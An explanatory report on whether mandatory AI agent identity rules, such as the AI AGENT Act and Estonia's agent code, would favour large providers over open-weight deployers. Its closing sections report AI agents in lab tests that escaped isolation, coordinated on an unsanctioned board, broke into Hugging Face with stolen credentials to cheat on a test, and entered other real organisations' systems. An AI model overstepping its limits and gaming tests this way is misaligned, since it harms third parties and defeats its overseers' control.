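# Would mandatory identity for AI agents entrench large AI providers and exclude open-weight deployers?

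## What would an identity requirement consist of, and who would have to meet it?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with limited human supervision. Researchers, and more recently lawmakers, standards bodies and companies, have proposed that agents carry an identity traceable to a responsible person, so that someone is accountable if an agent defrauds a customer or breaks into a computer system. Some proposals would also require a certificate or a financial guarantee. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who argue for agent identity, cite a report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700%.

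The main worry about such rules is that they would favor large AI companies, which can set up identity once for all their customers. Someone who runs an agent on their own machine would have to arrange it alone, and shops and banks might stop serving agents like theirs.

### One shopping agent, three deployers

An agent that buys printer paper might search several online shops, compare offers, fill a basket and pay. The same agent can reach a shop's website under quite different arrangements.

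A customer might subscribe to an agent from a large provider, a company that develops a model and sells access to it, often with its own agent. Everything runs on the provider's machines. The provider is then also the deployer, the party that puts the agent into operation, and the customer is the principal, the person the agent acts for.

Or a ten-person firm might build the agent on an open-weight model and run it for two hundred small offices. Anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters. Here the firm is the deployer and the offices are the principals. The company that trained the model may not know the firm exists.

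A hobbyist could instead run the same open-weight model on her home computer and have it buy paper for her. She is then both the deployer and the principal, and no company acts as an intermediary between her agent and the shop.

An identity rule has to place the obligation on somebody in this chain, and its wording can leave out the hobbyist. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployer" only for an organisation that runs AI systems for users. Under that definition the hobbyist's agent has no deployer, so a rule that requires deployers to issue identities leaves her with nobody to issue one. The wider sense of "deployer" includes her, because she deploys her own agent.

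### Identifier, proof of identity, certificate, bond

People use "agent ID" for several requirements that differ a good deal in cost and in what a shop learns from them.

The lightest requirement is to carry an identifier, a label attached to an agent or to one running copy of it. A label lets a shop recognise a returning agent, count its requests and block it if it misbehaves, but doesn't show who is behind it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes an identifier, which establishes that an AI agent was involved in an activity, from the registration it proposes, which also ties the agent to an identified legal person. Adding a name to the label helps little if the operator supplies the name. Google's A2A, a protocol through which agents find and talk to one another, uses "agent cards" that state what an agent can do and who operates it. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that no third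 party attests to the model behind a card or to its behaviour, so a malicious operator can publish any card it likes.

To prove who is behind an agent, an outside party must check the identity of a person or company and link it to the agent. A shop that sells to the agent then has someone to pursue if the purchase is fraudulent, even though it need not know the name in advance. Hadfield and colleagues compare their version to a licence plate, which means nothing to most onlookers but can be traced to the person responsible through a registry. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes China's national scheme, which goes further by splitting the record between two bodies. One can link a reference number to a person's true identity, the other can link the same number to the person's agents, and neither holds the full chain. Under that scheme, a deployer who runs hundreds of agents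 must register a new key and credential for each one but goes through the identity check only once.

Even a perfect link between agent and person does not guarantee that the agent is well built, that the principal wanted the purchase, or that the person named has any money. Chan and colleagues add that people could lend their IDs to others, or use them to obtain goods and pass them on, as adults do when they buy alcohol for minors.

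In certification, an assessor judges that the agent or its deployer meets a stated standard, for instance that the shopping agent deletes card details after use, or that a human approves every purchase above a set sum. The certificate covers only what is in the standard, and its reliability depends on the assessor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which sold privacy seals to websites, often without making any checks. One study found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. The paper adds that a claim about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated the longer the agent runs. Certification also doesn't require the owner to be named to the shop, since an assessor could vouch for an agent whose owner the shop doesn't know.

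A bond is a guarantee, usually sold by a surety company, that funds are available to pay claims against the bonded party. If the hobbyist's agent orders four hundred boxes of paper instead of four and the shop has a valid claim, the bond covers it up to its limit. The shop learns nothing from the bond about how the agent works. A bond makes little sense without proof of identity, because the surety has to know whose debts it is guaranteeing.

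An identity requirement may be nearly free to meet if it calls only for an identifier, but far from free if it calls for a bond. A hobbyist can attach an identifier to her agent in an afternoon. To prove her own identity, she has to find a body that will check her documents. She needs an assessor willing to examine a home-made agent to get it certified, and a surety willing to do business with her to get a bond.

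### How a digital signature works

A label that anyone can copy is of little use, and the usual remedy is a digital signature. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US government's standards institute, sets out the method. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft internet standard, apply signatures to agents. For the ten-person firm the steps are these:

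1. The firm's software generates a pair of matching keys, which are long numbers. The firm keeps the private key secret. Anyone may know the public key.
2. The firm publishes the public key at a web address.
3. When the agent sends a request to a shop, its software combines the private key with a condensed form of the details it is signing, such as the shop's address and an expiry time. The result is the signature, a string of characters that travels with the request, along with the web address of the public key.
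4. The shop fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and runs a check. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature and nobody has altered the signed details since.

The shop never sees the private key and doesn't need to have dealt with the firm before. It can also keep the signed request as evidence to show a third party, since the firm cannot easily deny having signed it.

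If the check succeeds, the shop may conclude that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. According to Meunier and Major, the check does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the purchase. An operator can abandon one address and start again at another. A thief who copies the private key passes every check. Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse it at the same shop until it expires, so the draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours.

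A signature of this kind therefore gives the shop only a reliable identifier. To show whose identifier it is, the firm needs a credential, which is a signed statement that the public key belongs to the firm. An issuer checks who the firm is and then signs the statement with the issuer's own private key. The shop checks the credential in the same way as the request, using the issuer's published key, and from then on relies on the issuer's care and honesty. Assessors and sureties can deliver their certificates and guarantees in the same form.

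The cryptography does not favour large companies, because a hobbyist can generate keys and sign requests as well as Google can. But she also needs an issuer that will sign for her and shops that will accept that issuer.

### Where the idea came from

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) developed the idea at length after some shorter discussions. Its model is the aircraft tail number, which identifies one plane and leads to its maintenance and incident history. Chan and colleagues wanted the same for each instance of an AI system, meaning a single running copy, which corresponds roughly to one chat session with one user. They chose instances rather than whole products because copies of the same system can behave differently. Users give them different instructions, and an attacker may hijack only one.

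An ID in this scheme contains an identifier and some attributes. For a first version, the paper suggests including a system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of known incidents, and links to any instance that created the agent or that the agent created. If the shopping agent spawned twenty helpers to search twenty shops, an investigator could follow the links from a misbehaving helper back to the original. The paper calls an ID verifiable if the system defends against three attacks: altering the ID in transit, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. It sets aside whether the recipient should trust whoever wrote the ID and whether the contents are accurate. Much of the competitive question depends on these two issues, because they give issuers and assessors their power.

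According to the paper, people would show an ID because others would insist on it. Governments could require banks to ask for one before an AI system makes a large transfer. Websites could slow down visitors without one. Businesses, and the software that individuals use to deal with other people's agents, could refuse to interact with agents that lack one, much as browsers warn users away from insecure sites. The paper favors IDs only in some settings, and singles out large financial transactions and services through which an agent can contact humans.

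They also discuss what might go wrong, particularly for people who run their own agents. If services start to require IDs, these people will need an easy way to get them, or they "could be locked out of services or be forced to use a deployer". As a possible model, they point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates automatically, but they leave the details to future work. Even if services don't refuse agents without IDs, agents with IDs might come to prefer to deal with each other. Those without could then be "severely disadvantaged", leaving their users little choice but to accept whatever loss of privacy the IDs bring. That loss could be considerable, since anyone who records an ID across many websites can build up a picture of its user. The final recommendation is for limited experiments, in which services may restrict the rate of requests from agents without IDs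 but still let them in.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which Chan published in 2025 with a largely different group, treats identity binding (checking a legal identity and linking it to an agent), certification and the agent ID as separate pieces, each with its own uses and failures. One way to certify agents is to audit the companies that develop or host them, but Chan and colleagues note that this could be ineffective if large numbers of people modify and run their own. A regulator who relies on such audits would therefore have a reason to dislike self-run agents, whatever their record. Chan and colleagues also warn that an ID system might not recognise IDs from rival systems, just as a restaurant cannot transfer its Yelp profile to Google. That would make the IDs less useful, but it could suit a dominant company by shutting out competitors. Once most websites have settled on one protocol,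 a poor choice may last because leaving it means losing traffic.

In August 2026, after a workshop of 25 people from laboratories, universities, industry and standards bodies, Hadfield and colleagues proposed a version that responds to some of this. It separates the traceable identifier from an "agent profile", which includes details such as the underlying model, the evaluations it has undergone and the scope of the agent's authority. Businesses dealing with an agent would decide how much of this information to require. A shop could ignore identity when selling a ream of paper, and a bank could ask for much of the profile before a large transfer.

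### Required by law, or by everyone who matters

A legal mandate is a statute or regulation that requires someone to identify an agent. One example is the AI AGENT Act, a bill now before the US Senate. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), providers of consumer shopping agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before their agents could use the interfaces that the bill would require platforms to open.

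Identity can become mandatory in practice without a law, if so many shops, banks and platforms refuse unidentified agents that running one is pointless. Hadfield and colleagues say an advantage of their proposal is that it could start with industry adoption, without new legislation. Encrypted web connections similarly became the norm without any central enforcement, largely because browsers and search engines pushed for them. Technical standards do not settle whether sites will refuse unidentified agents. Meunier and Major write that a site can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature, and that their draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently, but the draft does not prevent sites from doing so.

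The two kinds of mandate give the hobbyist different remedies, though they may feel the same to her because the shop turns her agent away in both cases. A law can exempt small deployers, and courts can review how officials apply it. A shop that quietly blocks her agent may owe her no explanation or appeal, and she would have to raise the matter with each shop separately. The two kinds can also mix. If a law obliges banks to collect IDs, she bears the consequences even though the legal duty is the bank's.

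### Three markets, two kinds of harm

An identity requirement could shift competition in three markets. In the market for models, open-weight developers compete with companies that sell access to closed models. In the market for agents, large providers and ten-person firms compete for the same customers. The third market is for identity services (issuing credentials, keeping registries and certifying), which barely exists for agents yet but would grow under a requirement.

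An identity requirement can reduce competition in one market without reducing it in another. Suppose shops accept only agents that run on the servers of a few well-known hosting companies. Hobbyists who run agents on their own machines would lose access, but the hosts may run open-weight models for their customers, so the developers of those models could do as well as before. Or suppose agents of every size can get credentials easily, but only from one issuer. The market for agents would stay open, but the issuer would gain the power to raise its fees later.

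Exclusion and entrenchment are also separate harms, and either can occur without the other. Exclusion is a deployer's loss of practical access to sites, payments or customers, whether through law, cost or refusal. Entrenchment is a lasting rise in the advantage of firms that are already large, beyond what better or cheaper products would give them. If customers move to a large provider because its agents make fewer mistakes, the move is neither exclusion nor entrenchment.

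Exclusion can happen without entrenchment. If issuers deal only with registered businesses, the hobbyist's agent can no longer buy anything, so she has to shop by hand or hire the ten-person firm. But that firm and dozens like it hold credentials and compete with the large provider just as they did before, so the large provider gains almost nothing from her exclusion.

An identity requirement can also entrench large providers without excluding smaller ones, which is harder to see. Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance costs every deployer $20,000 a year. A provider with a million subscribers pays two cents per subscriber, while the ten-person firm, which serves two hundred offices, pays $100 per office. Every shop still admits the firm's agents, but the firm has to charge more or earn less, and each year it has less to spend on improving the agent than it would have had without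 the rule.

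## Which laws and proposals would make agent identity compulsory?

The AI AGENT Act is before a US Senate committee, and Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on agent codes in November 2026. Neither is in force, and neither would require everyone who runs an agent to identify it. Under the American bill, registration would be a condition of a new right to use large platforms. The Estonian bill would make registering a code optional. The broadest duties are only proposals by legal scholars.

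### The AI AGENT Act: status and purpose

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. He introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported that its own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Warner is the only sponsor, and the bill has been referred to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

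The provisions described below come from the June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), except those attributed to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which analysed the bill as introduced. The firm describes the same main parts as the draft: a right to appoint an agent, a duty on platforms to admit it, duties of loyalty and care, and a registry at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

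The June draft and the introduced bill may treat self-run agents differently. The draft expressly counts a user who runs an agent only for herself as a "provider", while Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the introduced bill assumes consumers will get their agents from third parties. If Warner dropped the clause on self-run agents, a hobbyist who runs a shopping agent at home might not have to register, but she might also lose the right of access that comes with registration.

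Warner presents the bill as a competition measure. In its July summary, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), his office promises that startups will compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies. The reason for a registry, however, is security. His office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* cites the personality quiz through which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data as an example of a malicious app posing as a helpful one.

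### What a deployer would have to do

The draft gives each user of a large online platform the right to appoint an agent to shop, post and manage account settings there. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The draft calls this software a "custodial user agent", which it defines as an agent that the user has expressly authorised, within a set scope, and can dismiss. A "provider" is anyone who operates or offers such an agent, which includes deployers of every size, even those that have never trained a model.

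The draft would require a deployer to register with the FTC before its agent uses the interface that a large platform keeps for agents. It does not list what a registrant has to disclose. It allows but does not require the FTC to accept self-attestation, the deployer's own declaration that it meets the terms. The FTC, or a certification body it recognises, would then have to evaluate the registration within 180 days.

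It isn't clear whether an agent may operate during those 180 days. The wording makes registration the condition of access, without requiring the agent to pass the evaluation first. On that reading, a deployer could start trading almost as soon as it attests. But the FTC might treat a registration as incomplete until the evaluation is done. A new firm could then go six months without access to its most important sites, a delay that a large provider with other products to sell could survive more easily. The FTC would presumably settle this in its regulations, which are due within a year of enactment.

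Registered agents would also owe their users duties that no contract or consent can waive. An agent must:

- keep the user's data reasonably secure, and use it only for the service the user asked for, never for advertising or profiling;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing foreseeable harm or departing from the user's instructions and reasonable expectations;
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
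- keep real-time records of what it does and show them to the user on request;
- pass its authority to another company's AI system only with the user's specific permission, and only if that system is under the same duties.

The FTC could remove a deployer from the register for breaches. It could also seek civil penalties, and would have to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

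Certification is voluntary. The FTC may recognise independent bodies that publish standards at least as strict as these duties and periodically assess agents against them. A certificate in good standing creates a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC would assume the deployer had met its duties unless someone proved otherwise. This presumption is most valuable to deployers who cannot afford a long dispute, though they may also struggle to pay for the certificate.

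Under the draft, no single agent company or platform may own a certification body or supply most of its revenue. The draft does not stop three large providers from each supplying a third.

### What platforms would owe in return

Large platforms would have to maintain an interface for agents and offer access on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform that connects its own shopping assistant to its store would have to offer competing agents a functionally equivalent connection. Platforms would also have to publish documentation within 120 days of enactment and give notice of changes. Changes that unreasonably shut agents out would count as violations.

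A platform may charge agents that make unusually heavy use of it. The fee must be in reasonable proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of giving access, and a deployer can ask the FTC to review it. People who run their own agents could face higher fees if platforms judge an agent on an unfamiliar home server to be riskier than one from a well-known company.

Platforms must also set privacy and security standards for agents, as far as a threat to the platform or its users makes them reasonably necessary, and file them with the FTC for publication. If a platform turns an agent away for failing these standards, the draft prescribes the following steps:

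1. The platform reports the refusal and its basis to the FTC, which publishes the report without personal or commercially sensitive details.
2. The platform explains to the deployer why the agent failed.
3. The deployer has 14 days to fix the problem. The number is in brackets in the draft, a sign that it was provisional. The platform can keep the agent out in the meantime.
4. The deployer may appeal to the FTC, which may order access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the platform's own evidence.

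These protections go well beyond what a small deployer can expect today from a shop that blocks its agent, but they have two gaps. The draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal, so a firm could win after its customers have left. And the duties to report and explain apply only to refusals under the security standards. A platform may also refuse an agent because its deployer has not registered, because the agent has repeatedly facilitated fraud, or because the customer has withdrawn consent. The draft doesn't require an explanation for these refusals, and the deployer would have to challenge them through the FTC's general complaints procedure. A platform could therefore avoid the duties to report and explain by alleging repeated fraud instead of a security failure when it wants to exclude a rival.

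### The three deployers under the bill

A large provider would register once for all its subscribers, which gives it the advantage of scale that critics of identity rules fear. But the bill would also burden large providers in ways that small ones escape. Its ban on using customers' data for advertising would hurt companies that depend on advertising, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to push them towards subscriptions and flat fees. Because the draft's definition of an online provider includes AI services, a chatbot with more than 50 million US customers would itself count as a large platform, and its owner would have to give competitors' agents access to it.

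For the ten-person firm that buys supplies for two hundred offices, the bill looks mostly favourable. Its agents would gain a legal claim to enter marketplaces that might otherwise reserve their best connections for their own assistants. The draft's rules are the same for agents running on open-weight and closed models. The rule on passing authority to another company's system might slightly favour open weights, because a firm that sends each task to a provider's model may have to ask its customers' permission, while a firm that runs the model on its own machines would not. That depends on whether calling a model counts as delegation, which the draft leaves open.

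The firm's costs are harder to judge. The draft sets no registration fee, and fines rise with the number of users affected, so the firm's exposure per customer is no greater than the large provider's. But a small firm is burdened more by the fixed work of building the record-keeping, answering the FTC's questions, and meeting the separate security standards of every large platform its agents visit. The bill would have NIST identify open protocols for proving an agent's identity, registration and authority, or write model standards where none exist. If platforms adopt them, the firm might have to do the work of meeting platform standards only once. But if each platform adds its own requirements, the cost grows with every platform, and the large provider again has more customers to spread it over.

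The June draft treats a hobbyist as a provider, with the same right of access as Google. She also has the same duty to register, because the draft has no exemption for small deployers. Many of her duties would be owed to herself. For example, she must keep records and show them to herself on request, and she can't consent to her own agent's carelessness. The paperwork could be light if self-attestation is available. But if hobbyists registered in large numbers, the FTC would have to evaluate each of them within 180 days. It would probably either evaluate them cursorily or pass the job to certification bodies, which would expect to be paid.

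She could also decide not to register. The bill doesn't cover smaller shops, which could admit or refuse her agent as they do now. On a large platform, her agent could try to use the ordinary website through her browser. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address this arrangement. Warner's office says in its summary that only registered agents will be able to access large platforms, but the draft requires registration only for the agent interface. It allows platforms to refuse unregistered agents but doesn't require them to.

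Someone who runs her own agent would formally lose little. In practice, though, a platform that has built a separate access route for registered agents has a good excuse to block all the others. This could lock out people who run their own agents, as Chan and colleagues warned in 2024.

### Goodman's objections

The law professor Ellen Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, sympathises with the bill's aims but doubts anyone can yet achieve them. Her first objection is that auditing under the bill, as she reads it, needs reliable records of what an agent did and why, but no reliable account of an agent's reasoning is available. When several agents interact, it may also be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the one responsible.

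This objection seems too strong against the record-keeping clause, which requires only records of actions. Even a hobbyist's software can keep a list of the searches an agent ran and the orders it placed. The objection is stronger against the duty of loyalty. An agent might buy paper from a seller that pays the agent's deployer a commission, even though a slightly cheaper pack was available elsewhere. A log would show the purchase but not whether the commission influenced it.

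Goodman's second objection makes this worse. Consumers want several things at once, such as low prices, good quality and a clear conscience, and an agent often has to guess how they would weigh them. A wrong guess made in good faith can look much like a deployer favouring itself. A standard this vague tends to favour companies with lawyers, and it makes the presumption that comes with a certificate more valuable. The small firm may then need certification even though it is voluntary.

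Goodman also worries that the bill, especially its registration requirement, may rely on the FTC being more independent than it now is. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. A registry concentrates power because one decision to strike off a deployer would end its right to use every large platform at once. A large provider could fight that decision in court for years, while a ten-person firm might run out of money within months.

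The access half of the bill may not work either. Goodman points to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which also requires dominant platforms to connect with competitors' products. The EU has found it hard to enforce against Meta and Apple. If the FTC had the same trouble, small deployers would take on the duties of registration without getting much access. But she does not regard the technical gaps as fatal, since a law can push people to develop the missing auditing methods.

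### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's prime minister announced in June 2026 that the country would give AI agents official digital identities, and some newspapers reported that the agents would receive legal rights. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, calls this a misreading in his personal account, *Built for Delegation* (2026). Estonians already have digital identities and can authorise others to act for them online. The plan would extend that system to software without making the software a legal person.

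Under Estonia's AI agent registration plan, a person could register an "agent code" linked to their own identity, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which relays reporting by the public broadcaster ERR. The authorities could use a shared register of these codes to look up on whose behalf an agent is acting. The first version of the plan would have let people and companies register as many agents as they liked. By late October the government had narrowed it to one agent per individual, with a review before any further step.

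The Estonian code identifies the principal, whereas the American registry identifies the deployer, so different parties would benefit. The hobbyist could register her agent without any company's help. In the first phase, neither the ten-person firm nor the offices it serves could register agents, because they are businesses. If Estonian shops and banks came to expect a code, the firm would be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to cost or safety. Large providers could not register in their own names either, but their individual subscribers presumably could.

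According to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, the government gave other bodies twelve days to comment on the draft. Practitioners, state agencies and lawyers criticised it. The most damaging response came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In eleven pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. By the deadline no ministry had approved it, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

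Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told ERR that registration alone does not make an agent secure. The agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign, at a level of security comparable to the national ID card. Daily Baltic reports his argument that, without this, people might give broad authority to agents that are less well protected than they are, which would reduce overall security. His point is sound, because anyone can copy an unsigned code.

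But strong authentication would make it harder to run an agent at home, because the hobbyist would have to protect a signing key on the same computer her agent uses to read web pages written by strangers. Estonia's code is available to her partly because it has so few requirements.

*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November as an amendment to the Public Information Act. It still needs a vote in parliament. Teige writes that the bill would let people register a code, which suggests that registration would be optional. Registration could become compulsory in practice if enough services refused agents without a code.

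### China's scheme and the A-corp

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a Chinese scheme with one identity check per deployer, which would suit a small firm with hundreds of agents far better than Estonia's first phase. But the paper is about how to link agents to people while protecting their privacy, so it is weak evidence that Chinese law compels anyone to register, or of what would happen to a deployer who did not.

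Some scholars argue for a more general duty, such as the registration that *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes. *How to Count AIs* proposes having agents act through a registered company, which it calls an A-corp. An A-corp would have to present its credentials to those it deals with and verify theirs.

The second duty, verifying the other side, could spread the requirement without much policing. Under the AI AGENT Act, an unregistered agent can still trade with any shop that accepts it. If every A-corp has to verify the other side, an agent without credentials loses every trading partner that obeys the rule, and fewer partners remain as more business passes through A-corps. The ten-person firm already has a company and might only need to register another. The hobbyist would have to set one up for her agent to buy a box of paper. She might not mind if forming an A-corp took five minutes online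 and cost a few dollars, but she would probably go back to doing the shopping herself if it required annual accounts or a minimum amount of capital.

| Proposal | Status, December 2026 | Who must register | Who checks | What happens to those who do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act, US (terms of the June draft) | Introduced 21 July 2026; in committee | Anyone who operates or offers an agent that uses a large platform's agent interface, including a person who runs one for herself | The FTC or a certification body that it recognises, within 180 days | They have no right of access, and large platforms may refuse them; using the interface anyway is a violation |
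| Agent code, Estonia | Approved by the cabinet 12 November 2026; not yet law | Nobody; individuals may register one agent each at first | Authorities can look up the person behind a code | No known penalty; services might come to refuse them |
| National scheme, China | Described in a research paper; legal force unclear | A deployer who takes part, with a new key and credential for each agent | Two bodies, each holding part of the record | Unclear |
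| A-corp | Argued for by scholars | The company through which agents act | Other A-corps, each time they deal with it | A-corps would presumably have to turn them away |

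## How much safety does traceability buy?

The safety case for agent identity rests on traceability, the ability to link an agent's action to a person who can answer for it. The argument has three steps:

1. When an agent does harm, the victim or the authorities can find out who is behind it.
2. They can then get the agent stopped, or make that person pay.
3. People who deploy agents know this, so they take more care.

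Hadfield and colleagues point out that an agent's victims have no recourse if nobody can trace it. But victims can use an identifier to find out who is behind the agent only if they notice the harm, the agent was carrying the identifier at the time, and the identifier leads to the right person.

That person can be made to pay only if a court can reach them, they have enough money to cover the claim, and the law says who owes what. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the AI AGENT Act does not divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. A shop could therefore trace an unauthorised order to a particular user's agent and still not know who is liable for the loss.

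Deterrence depends on what share of the harm victims can trace to the firm responsible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm's badly tested agent costs shops $50,000 a year and that $10,000 of extra testing would halve the damage. If shops trace a tenth of the damage to the firm and recover those losses, testing saves the firm only $2,500, so it has no financial reason to test. If they trace four-fifths, testing saves it $20,000. Testing pays for itself only when shops trace more than 40% of the damage, so a small improvement in traceability may not change the firm's decision. And if the firm has only $5,000 in assets, it has no financial reason to test even when shops trace everything, because it can't lose more than that.

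### Four kinds of operator

Traceability can help even when an operator is careful. A hobbyist tests her shopping agent and gives it a spending limit, but one night it gets stuck and sends the same shop thousands of requests. If the requests carry a contact address, the shop can write to her and she can switch the agent off. Otherwise the shop can only block it, and she may not learn of the fault until it has affected several more shops. This benefit doesn't depend on deterrence, because she already wants to behave well. It requires only an address that she reads, not her legal name.

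A careless operator may ignore such messages. If a ten-person firm skips testing and its agents keep placing orders nobody wanted, the shops need the firm's name so they can sue it, or a registry that will give them the name. Identity helps directly here too, provided the firm can pay.

A malicious operator has no reason to attach a truthful identifier, and a fraudster will break a law requiring one just as he breaks the law against fraud. He may also work from somebody else's machines. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and then set up agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. An identifier tied to that infrastructure would have led investigators to the organisation rather than the attacker.

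Finally, an agent may have nobody in charge of it. Hadfield and colleagues worry about AIs without a human principal that run themselves on poorly monitored infrastructure. In a more mundane case, a company could dissolve while its agent goes on trading until the prepaid server account runs out. A registry might still hold the company's name, but no one would be left to answer for the agent.

Identity constrains malicious and ownerless agents only if shops, banks and hosting companies turn away agents that lack it. A fraudster then has to steal an identity, buy one or find a front man, all of which cost money and may leave evidence. An ownerless agent loses access to servers and payments when its credential expires, provided that only a person can renew it. Part of the safety benefit therefore comes from excluding unidentified agents, and a shop that does so refuses hobbyists' agents along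 with fraudsters' because it cannot tell them apart.

Refusing agents without credentials also shuts out honest people, and how many depends on how easy credentials are to get. Suppose 1,000 unidentified agents visit a shop in a month, ten of them sent by fraudsters. If the shop refuses them all, it keeps out ten fraudsters and loses 990 honest customers. If credentials were so easy to get that 900 of those customers had one, the shop would lose only 90. But if a hobbyist can get a credential in five minutes, a fraudster may be able to get one just as quickly. Stricter checks by the issuer make refusals more effective against criminals but also shut out more honest people.

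Refusal at a few critical points would do less damage. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. A hobbyist buying paper needs to do none of these things. The requirements would hinder an ownerless agent but do little about fraud in ordinary shops. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that overly tight limits on payments could drive agents to less regulated financial systems. Cryptocurrencies in particular have no identity layer, and nobody can reverse the transactions.

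### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-documented test of the argument is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, on machines that it meant to isolate from the internet. On 8 July agents found a way out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material to help them cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

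Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to study and had reported the attack to law enforcement. But it did not know whose agents they were, or whether they ran on a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or on an unrestricted open-weight model.

The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer, asking whether its data was affected. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to examine one of their test runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI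 system and the same outside account. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

A working identifier would have saved about a week at most. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion by itself, but it would have learned sooner who had its data. OpenAI would also have had an earlier warning about its own systems, where agents were still gaining new privileges on 19 July.

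It's hard to see, though, why the agents would have carried an identifier, since OpenAI had little reason to give one to agents that were never supposed to deal with outsiders. The agents did present credentials, but these belonged to Hugging Face users and had been exposed on the internet, so tracing them would have led to an innocent account holder. The credentials also made the agents look like ordinary customers at the point of entry, so a policy of refusing unidentified agents would have failed too. To keep them out, Hugging Face would have had to make its customers prove that they were not agents, a burden that Hadfield and colleagues list among the drawbacks of identity systems.

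OpenAI was an established company that came forward once it understood what had happened, but its agents behaved much like a malicious operator's. Even when the operator means well, an agent's identity helps only as long as the agent keeps using it.

Knowing the source did not always lead anyone to act, either. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity on the research network to a test run, and the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. It took the system offline and blocked the weaknesses it knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI knew throughout that the agents were its own. It concedes in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

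OpenAI stopped the tests within hours of the two companies making the connection, and had ended all use of the main model involved by 25 July. Whether it would compensate Hugging Face was less clear. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability and could not say whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

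### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents of Claude entering the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and, according to its later assessment, found no others as serious.

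Meta followed on 5 August, disclosing that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organisation's systems during a test. On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google said that it had made sure the companies knew, and that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems were real (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

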